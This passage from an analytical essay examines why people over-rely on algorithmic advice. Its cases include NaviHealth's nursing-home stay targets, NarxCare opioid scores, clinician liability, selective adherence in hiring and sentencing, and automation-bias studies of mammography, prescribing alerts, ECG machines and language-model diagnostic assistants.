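Ross and Herman documented such a target at NaviHealth, the company that makes the nH Predict algorithm. NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, which are publicly funded, run by private insurers and mostly cover older Americans. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's case managers enter a patient's diagnosis, abilities and living situation, and the algorithm estimates a length of stay from a database of 6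 million earlier patients. The case managers then recommend either more care or an end to payment, and a physician employed by the company makes the final decision.

In 2022, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's estimate. In 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with estimates of ten days each could stay a total of 101 days. If one of them needed 20 days, the case manager could allow it only by having the other nine leave a total of nine days early.

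The schedule also worked as a default. NaviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date, and anyone who thought a patient needed longer had to stop a process already under way. According to one training document, if a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, case managers should point out that the algorithm had compared the patient with similar people across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork.

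UnitedHealth denies that the tool determines coverage. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients. The company gave a similar answer to Healthcare Dive when patients' representatives sued over the algorithm. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed. It is less certain how strictly managers enforced it, since the evidence for that comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous.

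The case managers fit the description of forced reliance well, because they often disagreed with the algorithm and said so. The physicians who made the final decisions are harder to classify. In 2021, staff complained that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one of the physicians was not necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. That physician may have been careless, overloaded with cases or under pressure from superiors, and the reporting does not show which.

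Even an excellent forecast would have been a poor limit on a patient's stay. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that an estimate based on the average stay of similar patients is too short for anyone sicker than average. The physician Ziad Obermeyer raised the deeper problem that people also leave nursing homes because their money or insurance runs out. The algorithm learns from how long earlier patients stayed, which is not the same as how long they needed care, so using even perfect predictions as limits could send people home too soon.

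### When departing is punished

Some operators are formally allowed to override a system but have reason to fear the consequences. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, is the clearest medical example.

*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) reports that the system draws on factors such as how far patients travel to a doctor or pharmacy, how many doctors they see, how they pay, and whether they have a criminal record or a history of sexual abuse. People in rural areas or with complicated illnesses can therefore score highly for innocent reasons. The vendor, Bamboo Health, does not disclose enough for outsiders to reproduce the scores. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* reports that health records in more than 45 US states include the system.

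Bamboo Health states that the scores should "aid, not replace" medical decisions. Pozzi argues that practice contradicts this. Citing Oliva, she writes that doctors who prescribe opioids to patients with high scores risk a reputation as overprescribers and may lose their licences. She also retells the story of Kathryn, a woman with severe pain from endometriosis. A hospital discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist then stopped treating her because of her high score.

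Pozzi's paper is a philosophical argument and gives no count of doctors who have faced sanctions. She cites a study by Picco and colleagues that found more patients were losing prescriptions or their doctors because of such monitoring, but some of those doctors may have believed the scores. The fear of punishment is also hard to test against results, because if a doctor prescribes to a wrongly flagged patient and all goes well, nothing proves the doctor right, and the prescription still adds to the doctor's total.

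NarxCare's scores may be inaccurate. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the system from its technical specifications and measured the precision of their versions, meaning the share of flagged patients who have the problem. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with a reported benchmark of 0.75. The rebuilt versions may differ from the commercial one, so these figures do not establish how accurate NarxCare is.

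Milder burdens can also pressure an operator to follow the advice. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the specialist must document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and accept liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Most doctors could still override it, so the reliance is forced only where these burdens become prohibitive. A doctor who agrees mainly to avoid blame shows motivated reliance.

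### Who answers for the decision?

A doctor who could not check or depart from the advice may still be legally responsible for the result. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. The clinician absorbs liability for a recommendation despite having little influence over the system and little understanding of how it works.

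Their argument rests on the law in England and Wales. A patient who sues the developer must identify a defect in the software and prove it, which is difficult and expensive. The relevant statute dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software sold without hardware. Suing the doctor for negligence is easier. The hospital usually pays, but only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor can seek a contribution from the developer, but would face the same problems of proof, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

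In the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile, liability can make doctors more careful by raising their loss from an error. But if no available check can reveal the mistake, checking has no benefit, however large the loss. The doctor can then reduce the risk only by avoiding the system, and Lawton and colleagues expect that many would switch it off.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, warns that doctors could be liable both for following wrong advice and for failing to use an accurate tool, and proposes that hospitals protect clinicians who override flawed recommendations. Lawton and colleagues would change the advice itself. A diabetes program, for example, could show the likely results of each treatment instead of recommending one, which would leave the decision to the doctor and patient. They think clinicians could more comfortably accept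 liability for such a decision.

### Oversight without the individual clinician

Price's conclusion is more radical. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that regulators should stop depending on them to catch its mistakes. For now, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to show that their systems work safely with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of cases after a system is in use.

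Audits can reveal a pattern of errors that a single doctor cannot see. Suppose a developer reports that a program misreads 1% of X-rays, but auditors find five errors in 100 randomly chosen reports. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding five or more would be well below 1%, so the hospital would have good reason to investigate. A doctor who met those five errors over several months might never connect them.

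An audit does not help a patient whose old scar the program mistakes for pneumonia today, so Price's proposal suits systems that are safe enough without a person checking each case. It would also help small clinics, which often lack the staff to test systems themselves, but only if someone else pays for the audits.

### When should following be mandatory?

Forcing people to follow a system can be right if the system is reliably better than they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an aid that was right 90% of the time made 100 errors. Operators who caught half of its mistakes but overrode 10% of its correct advice made 140, so a ban on overriding would have prevented 40 errors.

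A narrower rule might do better still. Suppose the hospital allows doctors to override the program only when an earlier X-ray shows the same patch, which is true for 40 of the 100 wrong reports and 10 of the 900 right ones. If doctors override in all 50 cases, 60 wrong reports go uncorrected and 10 right ones are overridden, for a total of 70 errors. The rule lets doctors use information the program lacks and blocks harmful overrides.

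This defence depends on evidence that the system performs better on the institution's own patients. When Ross and Herman investigated NaviHealth, the company had published no study of how its algorithm performed in practice. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* also finds no evidence that NarxCare is safe or reduces overdose deaths. An institution that makes advice binding also has a strong reason to accept responsibility for the resulting errors, since it has decided that the operator's judgement should not count.

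### Is it still overreliance?

A hospital may require nurses to follow a system's advice. If it has good evidence for that rule, a nurse who follows the advice when the system is wrong has not relied on it too much by the process standard, although a count of outcomes would include an error. If the evidence is poor, there is overreliance, but attributing it to the nurse is misleading.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing contradicts it is not biased. The same applies to operators who cannot check the advice. NaviHealth's case managers did have contrary evidence, but they are not a case of bias either, because many of them recognised it and argued for longer stays, even when they were not free to act on their own judgement. Their rate of agreement with the algorithm would therefore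 reflect the company's targets and show very little about their trust in the algorithm.

It is more accurate to say that the institution over-relied on the advice and the operator complied, but this assumes that the institution believed the advice. If executives knew that the estimates were a poor guide to patients' needs and used them to save money, "wrongful use" would be a better description than overreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues apply that term to the Lavender targeting system. The NaviHealth documents show what the company demanded of its staff, but not what its executives believed about the algorithm.

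## When does an operator want the advice to be right?

Operators sometimes want the advice to be right because it confirms what they already believe, protects them from blame if the decision goes wrong, or lets them finish sooner and earn more. A doctor with such a motive may accept the false pneumonia report even though the old X-ray is one click away. The same doctor may reject a correct report because its answer is unwelcome, so motivated reliance goes together with underreliance.

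### Advice that matches a belief

People tend to accept evidence for their beliefs easily and hold evidence against them to a higher standard, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Selective adherence is the same tendency applied to advice, where the operator follows advice that fits a belief or stereotype about the person concerned and examines or disregards advice that does not.

The public-administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the term and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those given the algorithm's prediction followed it no more than those given the expert's, so the expected automation bias did not appear.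 Participants may still have given both advisers too much weight, which this comparison can't show.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person, which suggests that selective adherence depends little on whether the advice is automated.

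The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but only one of their experiments found evidence of selective adherence.

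Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for the same tendency in hiring. They asked 260 German-speaking adults, most without experience in human resources, to try out what looked like a program for screening job applicants. Participants saw eight men applying to be a manager and eight applying to be a software developer. Each applicant came with a photograph, a name, a short CV and a suitability score, which participants could raise or lower. The program then presented two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen beforehand, and participants could say whether they were satisfied.

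Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores for equally qualified applicants. The other half saw scores in which applicants with Turkish names were rated 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never became finalists. Only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased scores said afterwards that the program had favoured Germans. Of the 130 who saw fair scores, 15 said the same, so a few of the 54 may have been guessing.

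Participants did change the biased program's scores more than the fair program's. They were dissatisfied with 60% of the biased program's final selections, compared with 50% of the fair program's. Judging from the published averages, they narrowed the gap between the matched German and Turkish applicants by about 6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points when the scores were fair. They therefore undid perhaps half of the penalty. But people who edited the manager or developer scores more were no more likely to report a bias, so many may have corrected individual scores without noticing the pattern.

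The evidence that prejudice affected their reliance is weaker. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores more, but the correlation was small (0.16 in size) and appeared only for the manager's job. Neither negative feelings nor prejudice against Turkish managers was linked to how much people changed the scores. The measure also added up changes in both directions for all eight applicants, so a participant who marked the Turkish applicants down even further would have counted as relying less on the biased program.

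People with more negative feelings towards Turks were less likely to report a bias, as selective adherence predicts. But these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation, and the analysis seems to have included the 130 participants whose scores contained no bias to report.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites further experiments, by Green and Chen, in which people used algorithmic advice in racially biased ways. Together, the studies make selective adherence credible, but they don't establish how common or strong it is.

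A biased program may also suit someone who would not discriminate openly. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite Gattino and colleagues' suggestion that people use algorithms to legitimise discrimination. A recruiter who leaves an applicant's low score in place doesn't have to mark the applicant down personally, and can point to the program if the applicant is rejected and complains.

### Cover for judges

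Advice can protect operators from blame even when they doubt it. The Canadian survey mentioned earlier, of more than 100 judges and legal practitioners, found that they doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but favoured them for that protection. The survey comes from Kelly Hannah-Moffat's *The Uncertainties of Risk Assessment*, an article in the Federal Sentencing Reporter. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, describes such systems as providing "cover for human agents".

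The respondents also generally thought the tools were better than clinical or other subjective judgement. That is an ordinary reason to use them, since even a mediocre forecast can be more accurate than a guess. The survey therefore shows that self-protection was one of their reasons, but not that it was decisive in any case. It also recorded only opinions about the tools, so it doesn't show whether anyone accepted a wrong score.

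A score can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's chance of reoffending at 10%, whatever the score. If the judge releases the defendant, who then reoffends, the judge receives 100 units of blame after a high score and 20 after a low one. The expected blame for release is therefore 10 units after a high score and 2 after a low one, while detention always brings 5. A judge who wants to minimise blame will detain the defendant after a high score and release the defendant after a low one.

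The same motive can lead a judge to override the tool. If the judge puts the chance of reoffending at 40%, release after a low score carries 8 units of expected blame, so detention is still the safer choice for the judge. The public hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would not have reoffended. Judges who fear blame may therefore follow high scores and ignore many low ones.

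American judges use risk scores selectively. A research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges differ widely in how often they follow the scores, and that they follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant. In Kentucky, a tool introduced to reform bail increased racial disparities in pretrial release. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* adds that judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, typically for the worse.

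These patterns could come from stereotypes, fear of blame or a mistaken belief that the judge has noticed something important. Some departures may rest on real information, because a judge sees things in court that the tool's recorded data leave out. *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* gives a more innocent reason for valuing the tools, since the judges most often named the additional information as the main advantage. Their most common concern was that a tool could obscure bias. Having a tool did not significantly change where they recommended placing an adolescent offender, but it led them to recommend more intensive programmes for a high-risk one. Judges may be reluctant to name self-protection as a reason, though the Canadians were willing to.

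The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to limit reliance on scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had cited a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to set the severity of a sentence, and required them to explain which other factors independently supported their decision. A judge can therefore no longer justify a sentence by citing the score alone, but can still base the sentence on the score and find other reasons afterwards. The trial judge said Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody can check this.

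Accountability sometimes encourages people to hide behind advice, but it can also reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability had this effect, and describes the finding as relevant to experts in the public eye, such as elected judges. The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. Having to explain how they reached a decision gives them a reason to study the evidence, but if they expect blame only after a bad outcome, they have a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend.

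### Does agreeing protect a doctor in court?

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a similar reason to agree with a program if courts are more lenient toward doctors who do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with 2,000 American adults as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or unusual care, and whose patient later came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

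In another mock-juror experiment (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the system had also missed it. Both results give a doctor who fears being sued a reason to agree with a program, particularly when it recommends the usual treatment or warns of a serious disease. But the participants read only short descriptions, and a real trial would include expert witnesses and arguments from both sides.

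In England, judges rather than juries decide such cases. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors there have no general duty to follow AI advice, even when the system is more accurate than the average doctor. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The *Bolitho* case added in 1997 that this opinion must have a logical basis. A system's average accuracy does not determine what was reasonable for a particular patient, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued.

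On Berz's account, a doctor has to justify rejecting a recommendation only if three conditions are met. Using the system for this patient must have been lawful and clinically appropriate. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed the system, or the profession must have come to accept its use as ordinary practice. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor may reject the recommendation for a good reason, such as a feature of the patient that the system was not designed to handle.

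Following an endorsed system would normally count as reasonable practice, but Berz thinks a doctor could still be negligent for using it outside its intended scope or for blindly accepting a result that conflicts with the clinical signs. In the pneumonia example, the old X-ray would therefore give the doctor a strong defence for overriding the program, and would make accepting its report harder to justify.

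Some imbalance remains, because departing from endorsed advice calls for an explanation and agreeing with it usually does not. Berz proposes that doctors record how they weighed the advice, whether they accepted, modified or rejected it, and argues that courts could draw unfavourable conclusions when such records are missing. This would make thoughtless agreement less safe legally. Her article is a legal argument, however, and doctors act on what they believe the law to be, so a doctor who wrongly thinks that agreement is always safe has just as strong a motive to agree as if it were.

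### Explanations and responsibility

Explanations may make it easier to hand responsibility to a system. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 200 participants classified prices with advice from an AI. Some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The team counted how often participants gave up a correct first judgement for wrong advice, and how often they gave up a wrong one for correct advice.

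The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which directly reduced the adoption of wrong advice. But they also led participants to think the AI was more competent and to assign it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong advice. The team found no comparable effects on the adoption of right advice.

This fits the idea that people check less when they feel less responsible, but it is not yet evidence that they want to escape blame. A participant may place responsibility on the AI simply because it appears to have done the reasoning. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of responsibility, so people already inclined to defer may also have been inclined to see the AI as responsible. In a stronger test, researchers would give all participants the same advice and explanations, but tell some that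 they are accountable for mistakes and others that the developer is.

### When quick agreement pays

Some operators gain from agreeing with the advice because it is quick. An earlier section covers the effort that checking takes, but pay and quotas can also reward operators for skipping the check. Suppose an insurer pays a reviewer £1 per claim. If agreeing with the program's recommendation takes one minute and checking it takes four, the reviewer can earn £60 an hour by agreeing and £15 by checking.

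If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and a check reveals 60% of the mistakes, checking 100 claims takes an extra five hours and catches three errors. The reviewer could have earned £300 in those five hours by accepting recommendations unchecked. The insurer would therefore have to deduct more than £100 for each missed error before checking became worthwhile for the reviewer. A reminder to be careful is unlikely to have much effect when the difference in earnings is that large.

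Such reliance is motivated only if the reviewer is free to work more slowly and accept lower earnings. If the insurer dismisses anyone who reviews fewer than 400 claims a day, the reviewer has no time for proper checks, and the reliance is time-pressured or forced. Fatigue is harder to classify because a tired doctor may have too little attention left to study the old X-ray, which is a limit, or may be able to study it but want to go home.

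The evidence for convenience as a separate motive is mostly indirect. Matschak and colleagues argue that people have little incentive to examine every recommendation when they make many similar decisions and each one has little effect on them personally. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance. Pay for speed probably has the opposite effect, but those experiments did not test it.

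### What agreement rates hide

Motivated reliance can leave the overall rate of agreement unchanged. Two caseworkers might each decide 200 benefit claims with a program's advice. The program recommends refusing 100 claims and granting the other 100, and it is right about 80 in each group. One caseworker accepts 70% of both kinds of recommendation, whether right or wrong. The other wants to refuse claims, and accepts 95% of the recommendations to refuse but only 45% of those to grant, so both accept 140 recommendations in total.

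| Caseworker | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Claims wrongly refused | Claims wrongly granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 140 | 28 | 48 | 38 | 38 |
| Inclined to refuse | 140 | 28 | 48 | 63 | 13 |

Both caseworkers accept 140 recommendations, including the same number of wrong ones, and override the same number of correct ones, so they look the same under the usual four categories of reliance. An auditor can see the difference only by separating recommendations to refuse from recommendations to grant. The second caseworker welcomes recommendations to refuse and over-relies on them, accepting 19 of the 20 wrong ones. The same caseworker under-relies on the unwelcome recommendations to grant, overriding 44 of the 80 correct ones. Of this caseworker's 76 mistakes, 63 deny claimants a benefit they should have received.

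An auditor has to know what advice the operator would welcome before dividing the cases in this way. A caseworker with a budget to protect may welcome advice to refuse. A doctor may welcome advice that matches what they suspected before opening the report, but the auditor can't identify those cases unless someone recorded the suspicion. If a recruiter favours one group of applicants, averaging over all applicants may hide that preference, and so may averaging over recruiters whose preferences differ.

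### Could the same pattern be rational?

A difference between welcome and unwelcome advice does not prove that the operator had a motive. Someone with good prior knowledge should find advice more credible when it agrees with that knowledge. Bayes' rule states how much more:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the advice if the patient has pneumonia, divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. Suppose a program gives the right answer for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 80% of those without it. A report of pneumonia then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and an all-clear divides them by 4.

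From symptoms and an examination, a doctor correctly puts the chance of pneumonia at 90% for each of another 100 patients. The program reports pneumonia in 72 of the 90 patients who have it and 2 of the 10 who do not. It gives an all-clear to the other 18 patients with pneumonia and the other 8 without it. After a report of pneumonia, the chance that the patient has it is 72 in 74, or 97%. After an all-clear, it is still 18 in 26, or 69%.

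If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the doctor should treat all 100 patients. The doctor then makes 10 errors, while following the program every time would produce 20. Those 10 errors look like an extreme case of selective adherence, because the doctor accepts both of the program's false alarms and overrides all eight of its correct all-clears.

Unequal checking can be rational too. The decision to treat is wrong in about 3% of cases when the program agrees with the doctor, and in 31% when the program disagrees. The doctor therefore has much more reason to open the file after an unwelcome report than after a welcome one, even with no wish to be right. An observer who saw the doctor check only contrary advice might easily mistake this for bias.

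Some patterns are too strong for prior knowledge to explain. If the doctor had put the chance of pneumonia at only 60%, an all-clear from the same program should have lowered it to 27%. A doctor who still insisted on pneumonia would be giving the program less weight than its accuracy justified. The reason could be motivated reasoning, but the doctor might also have underestimated the program's accuracy. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what the doctor believed about the patient and the program before the report arrived.

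The prior belief can be a prejudice. A participant in the Dutch experiment who believed that minority teachers perform worse would have found a low prediction for such a teacher more plausible. Acting on that belief may be unfair and unlawful, but the participant need not want the prediction to be true. Better information might correct a false belief that is sincerely held, but someone looking for an excuse could ignore that information.

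To show that operators want the advice to be right, a study has to change what they stand to gain while keeping the case and the advice the same. If doctors accept the same pneumonia report more often after learning that the software company will take the blame for mistakes, their knowledge of the patient cannot explain the change. The studies of selective adherence instead varied the person being assessed, so they show that people relied on advice more in some cases than in others, but not whether they wanted it to be right.

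## Which forms appear in which clinical tools?

Experiments on clinical tools mostly show uncritical reliance, partly because of how the experiments are designed. Participants usually have the evidence in front of them, enough time to study it, no rule against overriding the advice and nothing to gain by accepting it. Time-pressured, forced and motivated reliance can hardly arise under those conditions, so the experiments are a poor guide to how common these forms are in hospitals. Evidence for these forms comes mostly from other settings, such as those where pathologists work against a countdown or doctors fear sanctions for ignoring a NarxCare score.

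| Tool | What the clinician sees | What a check requires | Form best supported | Also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | a suggested grade | reading the image independently | uncritical | time-pressured |
| Skin-cancer classifier | probabilities of diagnoses | examining the lesion, sometimes a biopsy | uncritical, weakly | forced |
| Prescribing alerts | a warning, or none | looking up the drug | uncritical | time-pressured |
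| ECG machine | a printed diagnosis | reading the tracing | none in particular | all four |
| Language-model assistant | a diagnosis with reasons | comparing it with the case and other references | uncritical | motivated |
| Back-pain tool | chances of benefit from treatments | history, examination and a scan | none in particular | all four |

### Mammograms and skin lesions

Radiologists use a standard scale, BI-RADS, to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a suggested grade with each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how many mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

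| Radiologists | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check each suggestion without extra information, since the mammogram was on the screen and grading it is their ordinary work. This suggests that they relied on the suggestions uncritically. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how well they would have done alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly without help, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by about 20.

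Final grades also can't show whether the radiologists looked carefully and then deferred, or stopped looking. Health Imaging quotes the team's worry that radiologists who trust such a system may "stop critically engaging with the AI results". An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* provides better evidence of this. When the AI wrongly gave an all-clear, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time. They seem to have missed cancers partly because they searched less, as the effort account of automation bias predicts. A radiologist in a busy clinic might search less for lack of time, and the eye movements would look the same.

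*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of presenting an AI's output on skin lesions. Some clinicians saw a probability for each possible diagnosis, and others saw a simpler result that sorted the diseases into two groups. Clinicians with good AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained the most. Faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

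A clinician can check advice about a lesion by looking at the lesion again, but some lesions look alike and only a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. A participant who has only a photograph can't order one. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because participants had no effective way to check the advice, which is closer to forced reliance than to carelessness.

### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may harm the patient. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients, and each patient's list included one drug dangerous to that patient. In some scenarios the software warned about the dangerous drug, in others it warned only about a safe one, and in the rest it gave no alerts.

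Students could respond to an alert by removing the drug or giving a reason for prescribing it anyway. A link in the alert opened a standard drug reference. The team told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and instructed them to check every alert and follow the reference if the two disagreed.

| Alerts | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
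| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts increased students' omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and their commission errors by 56.9, compared with no alerts. The increases ranged from 24.5 to 33.3 points for omission errors and from 51.7 to 65.8 for commission errors, depending on the scenario's complexity and whether students were interrupted. The acceptance rate, meaning the share of scenarios in which students obeyed a false alert, was 60% to 69%.

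Catching a missed danger takes more work than catching a false alert. After a false alert, the student has to look up only one drug. When the software misses a danger, the student has to compare every drug on the list with the patient's conditions and other medicines, because nothing points to the dangerous one. Students missed the dangerous drug in about half of the scenarios without alerts, even though the team had advised them to use the reference. Much of the 77.8% therefore reflects the difficulty of the task or a lack of effort that the software didn't cause.

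The commission errors are good evidence of uncritical reliance, because students had the time, a link to the right answer and permission to override. Lyell and colleagues add that in earlier experiments some people followed wrong advice even after opening all the information they needed, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Students also overrode correct alerts, sometimes because the patient usually took the drug.

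These alerts could still be worth having. Per 100 scenarios, students made about 57 errors without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the alerts help overall when they are correct in more than two-thirds of scenarios. That threshold would be different on a ward, where doctors have more experience and a mistake can harm a patient.

Ward doctors may also face many more alerts. In the review *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) warn that clinicians who receive many disruptive alerts may come to see verification as rubber-stamping. A doctor who has time to look up one drug may not have time to look up 40, so uncritical reliance in the experiment could become time-pressured reliance at work.

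### ECG machines

An ECG machine records the heart's electrical activity and prints the tracing with a suggested diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, which examined recordings that the computer had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. If both figures refer to all the misread recordings, about two in five of the accepted errors led to treatment.

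This is stronger evidence of harm than any of the experiments provide, since drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because the acceptance rate fits several explanations. A cardiologist who could have checked the diagnosis by reading the tracing but didn't bother relied on the machine uncritically. A doctor with a full waiting room may have had no time to check. Another may have been unable to read the tracing and had no cardiologist to ask, in which case the reliance was forced. A doctor could also have accepted the diagnosis to avoid blame, because untreated atrial fibrillation can cause a stroke and the printout would show that the machine had reported it.

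### Language-model assistants

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

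Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. As in the mammography experiment, no group worked without access to AI advice, so part of the difference may reflect the benefit of correct advice.

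Uncritical reliance is the most likely form here, because the physicians did not have to use the model and an average of 12.5 minutes per case seems enough to look something up. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. The course did not fully prevent overreliance. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, ChatGPT-5.1, with 72 trained physicians and again put errors into three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the team derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations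 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This suggests that some physicians in the other group could have caught more errors if they had known where to look. But a red rating is also new evidence that the answer is wrong, so the gain doesn't prove that the other group had been careless.

Some overreliance happens even when physicians examine the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how physicians responded when they disagreed with CORA and either the physician or CORA was right.

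| Physician's judgement of the sources | Adopted CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The 15 wrong decisions by physicians in the top right-hand cell don't fit uncritical reliance well. In each case, the physician had looked at the sources and concluded that they supported CORA's answer, but this check didn't reveal the mistake. Trusting the sources was also a fairly good policy, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. Cause and effect are uncertain, though, because a physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but not everyone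 can do that.

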